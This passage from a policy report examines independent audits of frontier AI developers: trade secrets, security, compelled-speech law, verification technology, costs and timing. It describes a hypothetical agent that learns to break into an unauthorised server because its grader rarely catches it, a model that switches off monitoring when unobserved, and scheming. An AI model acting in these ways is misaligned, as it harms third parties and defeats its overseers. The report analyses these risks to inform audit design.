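Repeat checks would transfer better to AI auditing. A regulator could have another team rerun a random sample of an auditor's tests on the same checkpoint. If the auditor had misreported 10 per cent of 3,000 results, a team that repeated 30 of the tests would have about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one misreported result. If only 1 per cent were misreported, the chance would be about 26 per cent. This works for questions with a clear answer, such as whether the model refused. On whether a model was trying to deceive its testers, the second team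 could easily disagree with the auditor even if both were honest.

Random assignment would be harder to copy from Gujarat, which had many auditors who could take the same measurements with the same instruments. Apollo, METR and Goodfire have different skills, and a random draw could send an interpretability company to check a developer's monitoring. The regulator could instead choose at random among teams qualified to answer a particular question, if there were enough of them.

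Gujarat also had a legal limit on pollution and a regulator that could punish factories for exceeding it, so an honest report could lead to a penalty. California and New York have set no equivalent limit on how often a frontier model may fail.

### Boeing and delegated certification

The Boeing 737 MAX illustrates a different problem, in which a regulator relies on the manufacturer's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets approved Boeing employees do much of its aircraft certification work. The MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on data from a single sensor. During development, Boeing made this software much more powerful, but important FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

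In 2020 investigators for a committee of the House of Representatives concluded that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. They also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of respondents who did certification work perceived potential undue pressure. Employees who did this work represented the FAA but depended on Boeing for their careers.

The closest equivalent in frontier AI is an internal auditor who certifies her own employer's model to a regulator. The case is less relevant to METR or Transluce, whose staff do not have careers at the developer to protect. But outside evaluators could easily repeat the FAA's mistake of judging an out-of-date description, especially if they can access only selected checkpoints.

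One disaster does not show that delegation always fails. The FAA had delegated certification work for decades while commercial flying became much safer, and it could not easily have hired enough engineers to do everything itself. Congress kept the system after the crashes but barred managers from interfering with the employees who certify aircraft and required the FAA to approve each of them. OpenAI, by contrast, approves Transluce's staff itself.

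### California's rules for auditors

Legislators can regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire any. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 provides for AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, lets members of the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors, and sets rules on auditors' independence from the companies they examine. A register can help a customer or a court identify who is conducting an audit, and the state could remove auditors who broke the rules. However, enrolment does not show that an auditor can find a hidden flaw in a frontier model.

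Under SB 813, as introduced in 2025, the state would recognise private organisations that set standards and certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits. That would give developers a reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The state would therefore have to check the certifiers, much as other teams checked the auditors in the Gujarat trial.

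Neither measure requires a frontier developer to undergo an audit, and neither does Governor Gavin Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26. The independence rules matter only if a developer chooses to have an audit or another law requires one. Unless that law also says who selects the auditor and who may publish the findings, a developer could hire a registered auditor and still negotiate both points with her.

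## Trade secrets, security and compelled speech

Developers have several reasons to limit what auditors see and publish. Competitors could learn their trade secrets, thieves could exploit the auditors' access, and the US Constitution limits the government's power to make a company speak. Developers often raise these objections together, but each needs a different answer. A confidentiality agreement can protect a trade secret, but it won't stop a hacker or settle whether a state may make a company publish a statement.

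### What developers keep secret

American federal law protects business or technical information as a trade secret if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and its secrecy gives it economic value. Competitors must not know the information or be able to discover it easily by proper means. EU law uses a similar definition. An owner can share a secret with someone who has promised to keep it and still be protected, but publication ends the protection permanently.

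Frontier developers protect their models' architecture, the data they collected and how they filtered it, and their training recipes, including the order of the stages and the rewards. They also protect how much computing power they used and how efficiently they used it. All of this can be evidence of risk. For example, training data may include material about pathogens, and computing records may reveal a hidden training run. In a post about its own security, METR (2026) puts architectures, training processes and internal incidents in its most sensitive category of data, above the outputs of unreleased models.

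An incident is unlikely to be a trade secret merely because customers would leave if they heard about it. Some of its details may still qualify, since a competitor could save money by learning which training methods failed.

### A reward that is both valuable and dangerous

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent by rewarding it with 1 point for finishing a task and deducting 0.2 points each time it asks a person for help. Customers like the agent because it seldom interrupts them, and competitors want to know how the developer achieved this.

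During training, the agent reaches a server that it has no permission to use. If it asks for help, it gets 0.8 points. If it breaks in, it gets 1 point, or 0 if the automatic grader detects the break-in. Breaking in therefore earns more on average than asking for help whenever the grader detects fewer than 20 per cent of break-ins. If the grader detects 10 per cent, for example, breaking in earns an average of 0.9 points, so the agent learns to break in.

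An auditor who saw only the agent's behaviour could count the break-ins. With the reward formula and the grader's detection rate, she could also identify a likely cause and work out that catching 30 per cent would reverse the incentive. Different readers need different amounts of this evidence:

| Recipient | What they could receive | What protects the secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | A statement that the reward favoured breaking in over asking, and whether the developer has changed it | The exact formula stays confidential | Readers cannot check the calculation |
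| A regulator | The formula, the detection rate and the training records | Legal duties of secrecy | Officials may lack the expertise to interpret them |
| An auditor bound by contract | The same evidence, with a chance to question staff | A confidentiality agreement, and perhaps a rule that she reads the formula only on site | She may later work for a competitor, and the contract may stop her from warning the public |

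Trade secrecy is a strong objection to publishing a model's confidential details but a much weaker one to showing them to an auditor. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

Competitors would learn something about how the developer trains its agents even from the public statement, which is why developers and evaluators have fought over redactions.

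### Secrets in a regulator's files

The leading American case on secrets given to a regulator concerned pesticides. Monsanto had submitted health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get its products approved, and said the data had cost more than $23.6 million. It objected to the agency's plans to disclose some of the data and use them to assess competitors' products.

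In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take property without compensation. Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the law promised when the company submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the law did not guarantee confidentiality, so Monsanto had no claim.
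- From then until September 1978, the law protected data that companies had marked as trade secrets. Disclosing those data would be a taking, and the government would have to pay.
- From October 1978, the law told companies in advance what the agency could disclose. Monsanto had no claim over data it then submitted in exchange for approval.

A legislature faces less legal risk if it announces in advance which audit evidence it will publish. California has promised to keep developers' summaries of internal risk confidential. If it later published them, a developer could compare itself to Monsanto between 1972 and 1978, when federal law promised confidentiality for the trade secrets the company submitted.

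Warning companies in advance that they must disclose trade secrets may not always be enough to make the requirement constitutional. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit that officials can grant in exchange for property. A developer could argue the same about selling access to a model, since neither California nor New York requires a licence for it.

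A case about drug prices may clarify the law. Oregon requires drug manufacturers to report information on costs, revenue and prices. The state can publish trade secrets if the public interest requires it, though it had not published any, according to the law blog inversecondemnation. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, reversed a ruling against Oregon's law.

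PhRMA, the industry association that sued, says the court held that companies in a highly regulated industry cannot expect their secrets to stay confidential (Bloomberg Government, *Pharma Group Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets*, 2026). PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in June 2026 the Court invited the federal government's views (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026). Even if Oregon wins, frontier developers could argue that their own industry is not yet highly regulated.

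Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the trade secrets and source code they obtain. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must keep it secure, and must delete it when they no longer need it. An official could therefore read the reward formula but normally could not publish it. The rule should also bind independent experts the AI Office appoints. It probably does not bind an evaluator a developer invites privately, so her duties would come mainly from her contract.

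### Auditors as a route for theft

Each person, laptop and server with access to a model's weights gives a thief another way to steal them, and a thief could retrain the model to answer dangerous questions. Auditing organisations are also usually much smaller than the developers they examine and have fewer security staff.

Public evidence about this risk consists mostly of single incidents, which don't show how often leaks happen. Authorised outsiders have leaked weights before. In 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA models with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. In 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its older models. Those outsiders had received copies of the weights, which an auditor working on the developer's own computers wouldn't need.

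Outsiders can also misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to only a few companies. Fortune (2026) reports that one member was a contractor for Anthropic, and that the group guessed the model's location using information leaked from the AI training company Mercor. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the breach affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. The breach involved a supplier, but an auditor's account could be misused in the same way.

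METR (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of how it protects developers' material. It says that only staff working on an evaluation can see an unreleased model's outputs, and that they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". Employees must log in with strong authentication, mostly from approved devices, and outside experts test METR's security at least once a year.

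Two incidents in 2026 tested these protections. In March a METR researcher, who had no access to sensitive material, ran AI agents on a personal cloud server whose login check had failed. An attacker asked an agent for the key to METR's account for public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use a lot of computing power and the developer had given it the credits for free. METR kept access to confidential models separate, so the attacker did not reach any of them.

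In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database to the internet. It was supposed to contain only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had included some sensitive outputs by mistake. An independent researcher reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it.

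These incidents support developers' reluctance to send confidential material to an auditor's systems. They are weaker evidence against letting the auditor work inside the developer's systems, where the developer monitors activity. Criminals could still bribe or trick the auditor, but they could do the same to the developer's employees.

Developers can also limit how fast data leave the building. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which a thief would need more than 11 days to copy at one megabyte a second. The limit would not protect the reward formula, which an auditor could memorise.

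Publishing an audit's findings can also help attackers. If an auditor published the exact prompt that got past a filter for questions about pathogens, attackers could use it the same day. The auditor could instead publish how long the team took to find the weakness and whether the developer had fixed it, and give the prompt only to the developer and the regulator.

### When a state may make a company speak

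The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to censor it. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) explain that whether a court upholds a disclosure law can depend on which of three tests it applies.

The most lenient test for compelled commercial speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no fees, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe costs. Under this test, a state can require factual and uncontroversial commercial statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial government interest and not unduly burdensome.

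Courts may apply an intermediate test to commercial speech that does not qualify for the Zauderer test. The state must then show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and demands no more than necessary. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to other compelled speech. This test requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn law, and laws rarely survive it.

The lenient test has become harder to rely on since *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost state services that included abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion was a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation.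 The court applied strict scrutiny because it did not consider the reports commercial speech, but it suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies.

In a climate case decided on 9 November 2026, the Ninth Circuit drew a distinction that matters for AI. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026), the court let California require large companies to report their own emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably could not require reports on climate-related financial risks, because these called for predictive and subjective judgements.

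By that reasoning, a state would take less legal risk by requiring a developer to publish how many of 3,000 dangerous requests got past its filter than by requiring it to publish a prediction of catastrophe. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, which involve some prediction. California could reply that these summaries concern the company's own product and safeguards, and that the law doesn't dictate their conclusions. The climate ruling does not settle whether a state can require such summaries.

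### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to Chambers and Partners' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI (now SpaceXAI), the developer of Grok, sued over the law in December 2025, arguing that it compels speech, destroys trade secrets and is too vague.

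In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers compare models, but applied the intermediate test instead of Zauderer. He thought it was too early to decide whether the law required more than necessary, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win its speech claim.

The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position, Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

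The appeal concerns only whether to suspend AB 2013 while the case continues, but the court's reasoning could affect other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI on speech grounds could threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A ruling based on trade secrets or vagueness would probably endanger fewer laws. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, has sided with California on the speech claim. It argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products.

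### Whether an audit finding is compelled speech

An audit law can avoid much of this dispute by requiring the developer to give an auditor access to its records and leaving the auditor to state the conclusion, so that the developer does not have to express a view about its model. The developer could still object under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a police demand for guest records before facing a penalty for refusing. An audit law could address this concern by having a neutral decision-maker rule on disputed requests, as Casper and colleagues suggest.

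If the auditor publishes the report under her own name, the conclusion is her speech. A law that makes the developer post her finding on its website again raises the problem of compelled speech, especially if the finding is a judgement such as "this model is unacceptably dangerous". American listed companies already have to file their auditors' opinions, but financial auditors have detailed rules that AI auditors lack. A law that had the auditor or the regulator publish the report would be safer from legal challenge.

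Reporting privately to a regulator does not entirely remove the constitutional question. Oregon law requires drug companies to report to the state, and PhRMA has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether such a requirement should face only intermediate scrutiny, according to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day* (2026).

### Checking a model without taking a copy

The simplest technical protection is a secure room at the developer's offices. The auditor leaves her phone outside, reads the reward formula on a computer with no internet connection, and lets the developer check her notes for secrets before she goes. American courts commonly allow experts to inspect source code in a similar way. The method works for frontier models today and allows almost any kind of check, including interviews. But the auditor is using the developer's computer, so she cannot be sure it shows her the real files. The developer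 could also cut more from her notes than secrecy requires.

With remote queries, she sends her tests to the developer's computers and receives the results. An ordinary server would let the developer read her questions. Protected hardware can hide them in these steps:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program that runs the tests and releases only stated results.
2. The developer supplies encrypted weights, and the auditor supplies encrypted questions.
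3. A processor decrypts both inside a sealed area that the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read.
4. The program runs the model and releases, for example, the number of refusals.

Nvidia's AI chips have supported confidential computing, which protects data during processing, since the H100 generation, so it can be used with large models. Running a frontier model across many chips is harder, because the data must stay protected as they move between chips. An auditor who receives only aggregate results also misses individual replies that might reveal an unexpected fault, but more detailed results can leak secrets. In 2024, researchers used OpenAI's public interface to recover one entire layer from each of two small models for less than $20.

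The auditor also needs to know that the processor ran the agreed program on the right model, and attestation is meant to show this. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key in each chip. Software in the sealed area calculates a fingerprint of the weights and the program, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single weight. The chip signs the fingerprint, and the auditor checks the signature. If the servers that customers use produce the same signed fingerprint, she has good evidence that they run the checkpoint she tested.

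Attestation does not cover servers that the developer leaves out of the scheme, and those servers might run a version with no filter. It can also fail if someone tampers with the hardware. In 2025 researchers used a device costing less than $1,000 to read data travelling to a server's memory, and extracted secret keys that let them forge attestations. A dishonest developer would have the physical access this attack needs. Attestation today therefore protects better against mistakes than against deliberate cheating by the developer.

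A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to its model's weights, which hides them but prevents the developer from swapping them later. When the auditor sends a question, the developer returns the answer with a proof that the model with the committed weights produces that answer. The auditor can check the proof without learning the weights, and the developer could not feasibly forge one for a different model.

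The proof establishes only that the committed model gave that answer. It cannot show that the answer is safe or that the model failed to recognise the test. It also cannot show that customers receive the same model, unless the developer produces proofs for their answers too. Proofs also take a lot of computing time. In 2024 a system called zkLLM took just under 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 3,000 such proofs would take about a month on the same equipment. Proving full written answers from a frontier model would take longer, because each answer normally needs many passes and frontier models are far larger.

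Proving how a developer trained its model is harder still. Another system from 2024, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million weights. A frontier training run takes many thousands of steps, on a model at least tens of thousands of times larger. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer's reward formula trained its agent to break into servers still has to read that formula and the training records herself.

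## Cost, delay and the supply of auditors

An audit can be expensive even if the auditor charges a low fee to review a developer's training records. The developer's engineers have to stop work to answer the auditor's questions, and if the law keeps the model off the market until the audit is finished, customers wait and competitors gain time.

### The auditor's fee and computing time

Brundage and colleagues give the most specific fee estimates. They think an AAL-1 audit, which takes a few weeks to a few months, might cost $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and continuous auditing at AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They describe these figures as loose and very uncertain. Some of the contributors also work for evaluators, which gives them a reason to make audits look affordable.

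The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, told the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars". NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) contrasts this with another commenter's view that audits cost little compared with developing the AI system. Both can be right, depending on the size of the company.

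Running a published test once usually costs far less than an audit. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, costs several hundred dollars with a frontier model. A related test that includes images cost more than $2,200 with the most expensive of three models. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) omitted one test of Claude Opus 4.1 because of its expected cost, about $20,000.

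Cheap tests can underestimate what a model can do. *More compute, more capability*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports how models performed when allowed more tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the institute estimated that the best models could usually complete cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. No model completed a simulated network attack, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, until the testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens. An auditor whose budget covered fewer tokens would have concluded that no model could complete the attack.

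If tokens cost $10 per million, an auditor who runs 100 tasks ten times each would spend $25,000 at 2.5 million tokens per run and $500,000 at 50 million. Developers sometimes give evaluators free tokens, as METR acknowledges on its website, but this makes the evaluators more dependent on the developers.

### The developer's staff time

The Future Society, an advocacy group that wanted stricter European rules, estimated what developers would spend on complying with the toughest draft of the EU AI Act then under negotiation. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives these figures for a model trained with 10^26 operations:

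- about €644,000 for five extra employees to carry out internal evaluations for just over five months
- about €410,000 for an external evaluation
- €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for controlling how the company works

The total is about €1.4 million, or 0.07 per cent of an estimated investment of almost €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the share is 1.34 per cent. These percentages are small partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can use again for other models. The figure of five extra employees is also a guess. Still, the outside evaluator's bill may be the smaller part of the cost, since the developer's own work comes to about two and a half times as much in this estimate.

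Official European estimates from 2021 were much higher, but they covered AI in general and came before ChatGPT. DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports that a study for the European Commission put the cost of compliance at 17 per cent of total AI investment costs. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the Commission's assessment as a starting point and predicted that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years.

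Much of the argument concerned quality management systems. CEPS (2021), a research institute that worked on the Commission's study, said that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. It objected that critics had applied the full cost to small companies, although a company that already has a system pays less. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports Commission staff as saying that most companies making AI systems already have one. *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the Act in The Parliament Magazine, cites a more recent industry figure from the German AI Association of €300,000 a year, of which more than €200,000 is for certification. None of these figures measures the cost of letting outsiders investigate a frontier developer.

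### Six auditors for a year

A rough budget shows how much the size of the company matters. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the US government to test more models, estimated that one technical employee at a government testing centre costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and other overheads. It added 10 per cent for other costs, then 8 per cent of the new total for computing.

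A team of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, would cost $2.1 million, or $2.31 million with the extra 10 per cent. Computing would add about $185,000, bringing the total to about $2.5 million. The table compares this total with the AAL-1 fee, and with the cost of a team whose members cost $2 million each because the auditor has to match pay at AI companies.

| Audit | Yearly cost | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $50 million revenue | Share of $10 million revenue |
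|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AAL-1 audit | $300,000–600,000 | 0.06–0.12% | 0.6–1.2% | 3–6% |
| Six people at $350,000 each | $2.5 million | 0.5% | 5% | 25% |
| Six people at $2 million each | $14.3 million | 2.9% | 29% | 143% |

The computing budget is probably too low, since the illustrative tests above would alone cost $500,000. But even if computing cost ten times as much, an audit by the team at government pay would cost about $4.2 million, or 0.8 per cent of $500 million. The calculation leaves out the developer's staff time and any delay, and a company that is losing money may struggle to pay even 0.5 per cent of its revenue. Even so, the fee seems a weak objection to auditing companies such as OpenAI and a strong one to auditing a start-up with $10 million in revenue.

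### What the revenue threshold leaves out

California and New York apply most of their duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If an audit law used the same threshold, a start-up with less revenue would not have to pay for an audit. The requirement that a developer has used more than 10^26 operations in training also excludes most small companies. The Future Society estimated that anyone training at that scale has invested nearly €2 billion, although falling chip prices will have reduced that figure.

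Revenue is a poor guide to danger, however. Safe Superintelligence Inc. has put little emphasis on finding customers, so a company like it could build a very powerful model and stay below the revenue threshold. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have avoided this problem by covering developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). That version also covered some smaller models derived from large ones, which a test based on training computation could otherwise miss.

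Developers that give their model weights away may also earn little from them. A company that specializes in open-weight models could fall below the threshold, while Meta would exceed it because of its advertising business, even if both released equally dangerous models.

A fixed threshold also treats similar companies differently. A developer with $499 million in revenue would pay nothing, while one with $501 million would pay for the whole audit. This jump is unlikely to distort much when the audit costs 0.5 per cent of revenue, but it would matter more at 2.9 per cent. A levy that grows with revenue would avoid it. One proposed Californian ballot measure would fund a new AI commission partly through annual charges of up to 0.5 per cent of a company's California revenue, or in some cases of its research spending in the state (California Legislative Analyst's Office, *Fiscal Impact Estimate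 Report*, 2026). The Legislative Analyst's Office expects the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Running only a register of AI auditors, as California's AB 1405 proposes, would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to a California Legislature analysis.

Small developers may still face costs even if the law exempts them, because hospitals or banks could start asking every supplier for an audit report once the largest suppliers have one.

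### NTIA's case for required evaluations

NTIA weighed these objections in March 2024 and supported requiring independent evaluations "where warranted". It thought they would provide a check on false claims and encourage better methods, though it accepted that auditors lacked standards to work to and that the costs would fall especially on smaller businesses. Business groups had asked the government to let companies assess themselves, or said it was too early to require outside audits.

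NTIA argued that the costs could be managed. A central board could write one set of standards for everyone, auditors could build on a company's internal checks, and government or industry bodies could help companies comply. NTIA also suggested limiting auditors to specific questions instead of giving them all the underlying data. This would save money and protect secrets, but it could keep auditors from finding unexpected problems, as could the agreed list of questions in the Hugging Face inquiry.

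NTIA did not itself estimate the cost or the benefit, so its conclusion is a judgement about which risk is worse. The phrase "where warranted" also leaves open which developers should have to pay.

### Who could do the work

The US government's main testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of about $15 million, according to Sexton (2026) in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Part of that is a temporary loan. The Institute for Progress reports that the president has requested $27 million for the 2027 financial year, but it thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do all the tasks the government has given it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger version that would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to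 run. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. All three are arguing for a bigger agency, but they roughly agree on how much it would need each year.

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, nearly six times CAISI's at the exchange rate in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But it can pay most employees no more than £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down multimillion-dollar offers from AI companies. An institute that relies on people accepting much lower pay would find it hard to grow quickly.

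Non-profit evaluators have raised money faster than most would have expected. METR was to receive about $17 million from a large charitable award in October 2024 (METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024)), and in August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new commitments. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in general support in October 2026 for Epoch, a non-profit that tracks and tests AI models, and $600,000 for computing in July. But donations can stop, and more money does not immediately increase the number of experts. Barnes explains in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff because it needs people who can judge increasingly complex safety arguments.

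No register shows how many people could audit a frontier developer. By Zhu's count, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Giving each a team of six auditors would take 72 people, nearly as many as the British institute's whole technical staff. Jacob Krell argued that six people were too few for Anthropic. If each company needed 20, the total would be 240.

### More auditors or shallower audits

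A mandate would give people a reason to become auditors. Twelve teams at $2.5 million each would bring in $30 million a year, twice CAISI's current budget, and firms could hire and train staff expecting regular work. Private firms such as Artificial Analysis already run simpler tests, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes their rise to benchmarking costs that many academic groups could not afford. However, running a standard benchmark is much easier than working out from internal records whether a company has hidden a dangerous training run.

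In the first few years, a mandate might mostly raise auditors' pay and draw staff away from government institutes and developers' own safety teams. Strict independence rules would also shrink the pool of auditors, since many experts own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics as auditors and letting recent employees of developers do narrow technical work under an independent lead auditor. They also warn that auditors may refuse the riskiest clients for fear of lawsuits, so they favour limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

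If the law requires more audits than qualified people can carry out, Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to cut corners. An auditing firm could run a few cheap tests, accept the developer's word for the rest, and issue a report. An audit that stopped at 2.5 million tokens per task might look thorough but miss the abilities that matter most.

Legislators can reduce this danger by leaving more time between passing a law and requiring audits. One version of SB 53 would have required yearly compliance audits only from 2030, according to a California Legislature analysis, though the final law dropped them. Illinois has allowed only months between passing its law and the start of its audit duties in 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes these audits as checks that a developer's safety processes are operating as intended. Lawyers and accountants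 could do some of that work, so Illinois may find enough auditors for it. That would be weak evidence that there are enough people to examine a model's weights or search for hidden behaviour.

### Delay and competition with China

Developers and officials who worry about China may care more about delay than cost. They argue that American companies lead by only a few months, that Chinese companies would not have to wait for an American auditor, and that each review would therefore shorten that lead.

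Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough measure of how far Chinese models trail. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the general gap at about four months in May 2026.

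The EU's Code of Practice suggests a minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations. If a developer did nothing else during the review, 20 working days would use up roughly a quarter of a four-month lead, and a three-month AAL-2 audit would use up three quarters. The objection is therefore serious for long audits that start only when a model is ready for release.

The comparison still tests the argument only partly. It measures released models, but a developer can use a model internally and start training its successor while the model is under review. It also compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, and the British figures cover only cybersecurity. If open developers learn from the outputs of released American models, delaying those models would also delay the open ones. A four-week wait before every release delays each one by four weeks, but the gap does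 not grow with each model unless losing income or customer feedback slows the next one.

Some useful checks are quick. The British institute's red team got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours, The New York Times reports, and the institute published findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The institute had no power to delay a release and no information about how the developers trained their models, so these cases don't show how long a full audit would take. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that, for risks from misaligned AI, assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than examining one model just before its release. Such assessments need not delay any particular release.

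A slow regulator could cause much longer delays. Sexton, who supports compulsory vetting, concedes that the US Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision, whereas developers release new models every few months. But governments can also disrupt access to models when the law doesn't require reviews. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worldwide, after another company reported a way around its safeguards. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining its decision. A developer can plan for a four-week review more easily than for an order like that.

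### What waiting costs and what a check might save

While a model is under review, customers go without its improvements over the best model they can already use. For many tasks those improvements are small, and a month-long review only delays them. The loss can be large in security work, where a model that finds a flaw a month earlier might prevent a break-in, or in medicine, where patients may not be able to wait.

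Whether a review is worth the delay depends on the benefits it postpones, the size of the harm it might prevent and how much it lowers the chance of that harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model would bring its users $10 million more in benefits each week than the old one, so that a four-week review costs $40 million. If the harm is an incident costing $1 billion, the property damage threshold for a catastrophic risk under SB 53, the review is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of such an incident by at least 4 percentage points. If the model's extra benefits are worth $100 million a week, the review would have to lower the chance by 40 points, which is implausible for most releases. With the same weekly benefits but a disaster costing $100 billion, a reduction of 0.4 points would be enough.

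Nobody has measured how much a review lowers the chance of a disaster. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and developers try to fix the gaps it reports, so reviews can make models safer. But this does not show how many of those gaps would have led to serious harm.

The timing of an audit also matters. A review before release would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but an auditor already working inside OpenAI could have raised the alarm without delaying any product.

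## Making release depend on the result

Most proposals for compulsory checks require them "before deployment", which usually means before customers can use the model. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in January. From February, its staff use it to write code, run experiments and produce training data for the next model. An auditor arrives in late June, a week before the planned release. She finds that the model sometimes switches off monitoring software when nobody seems to be watching.

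A regulator could still keep the model from customers. But the model has been in use for five months, and some of the code it wrote may now run in the company's monitoring tools. One of its agents may have broken into another company's servers. Thieves may have copied its weights, and the next model may have learned the same habit from its outputs. The company can review the code and retrain the next model, but it cannot undo a break-in or make thieves delete a stolen copy.

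The attack on Hugging Face happened between training and release. Apollo Research argued in September 2026 that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught incidents like this one, which began much earlier in development. It concluded that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm."

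Apollo Research is right about the timing, but that alone does not show that evaluators need an employee's access. A government tester could examine an earlier checkpoint without working at the company. Apollo has a better argument for letting outsiders study training runs. It accepts that developers know their own runs better than any outsider could. But detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own, takes different skills, which do little to help a company compete. One outside group could therefore develop these skills and use them at several developers. Apollo says this works only if such assessments become normal across the industry, which would also bring Apollo more work.

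### When to check

The best time for a check depends on the danger.

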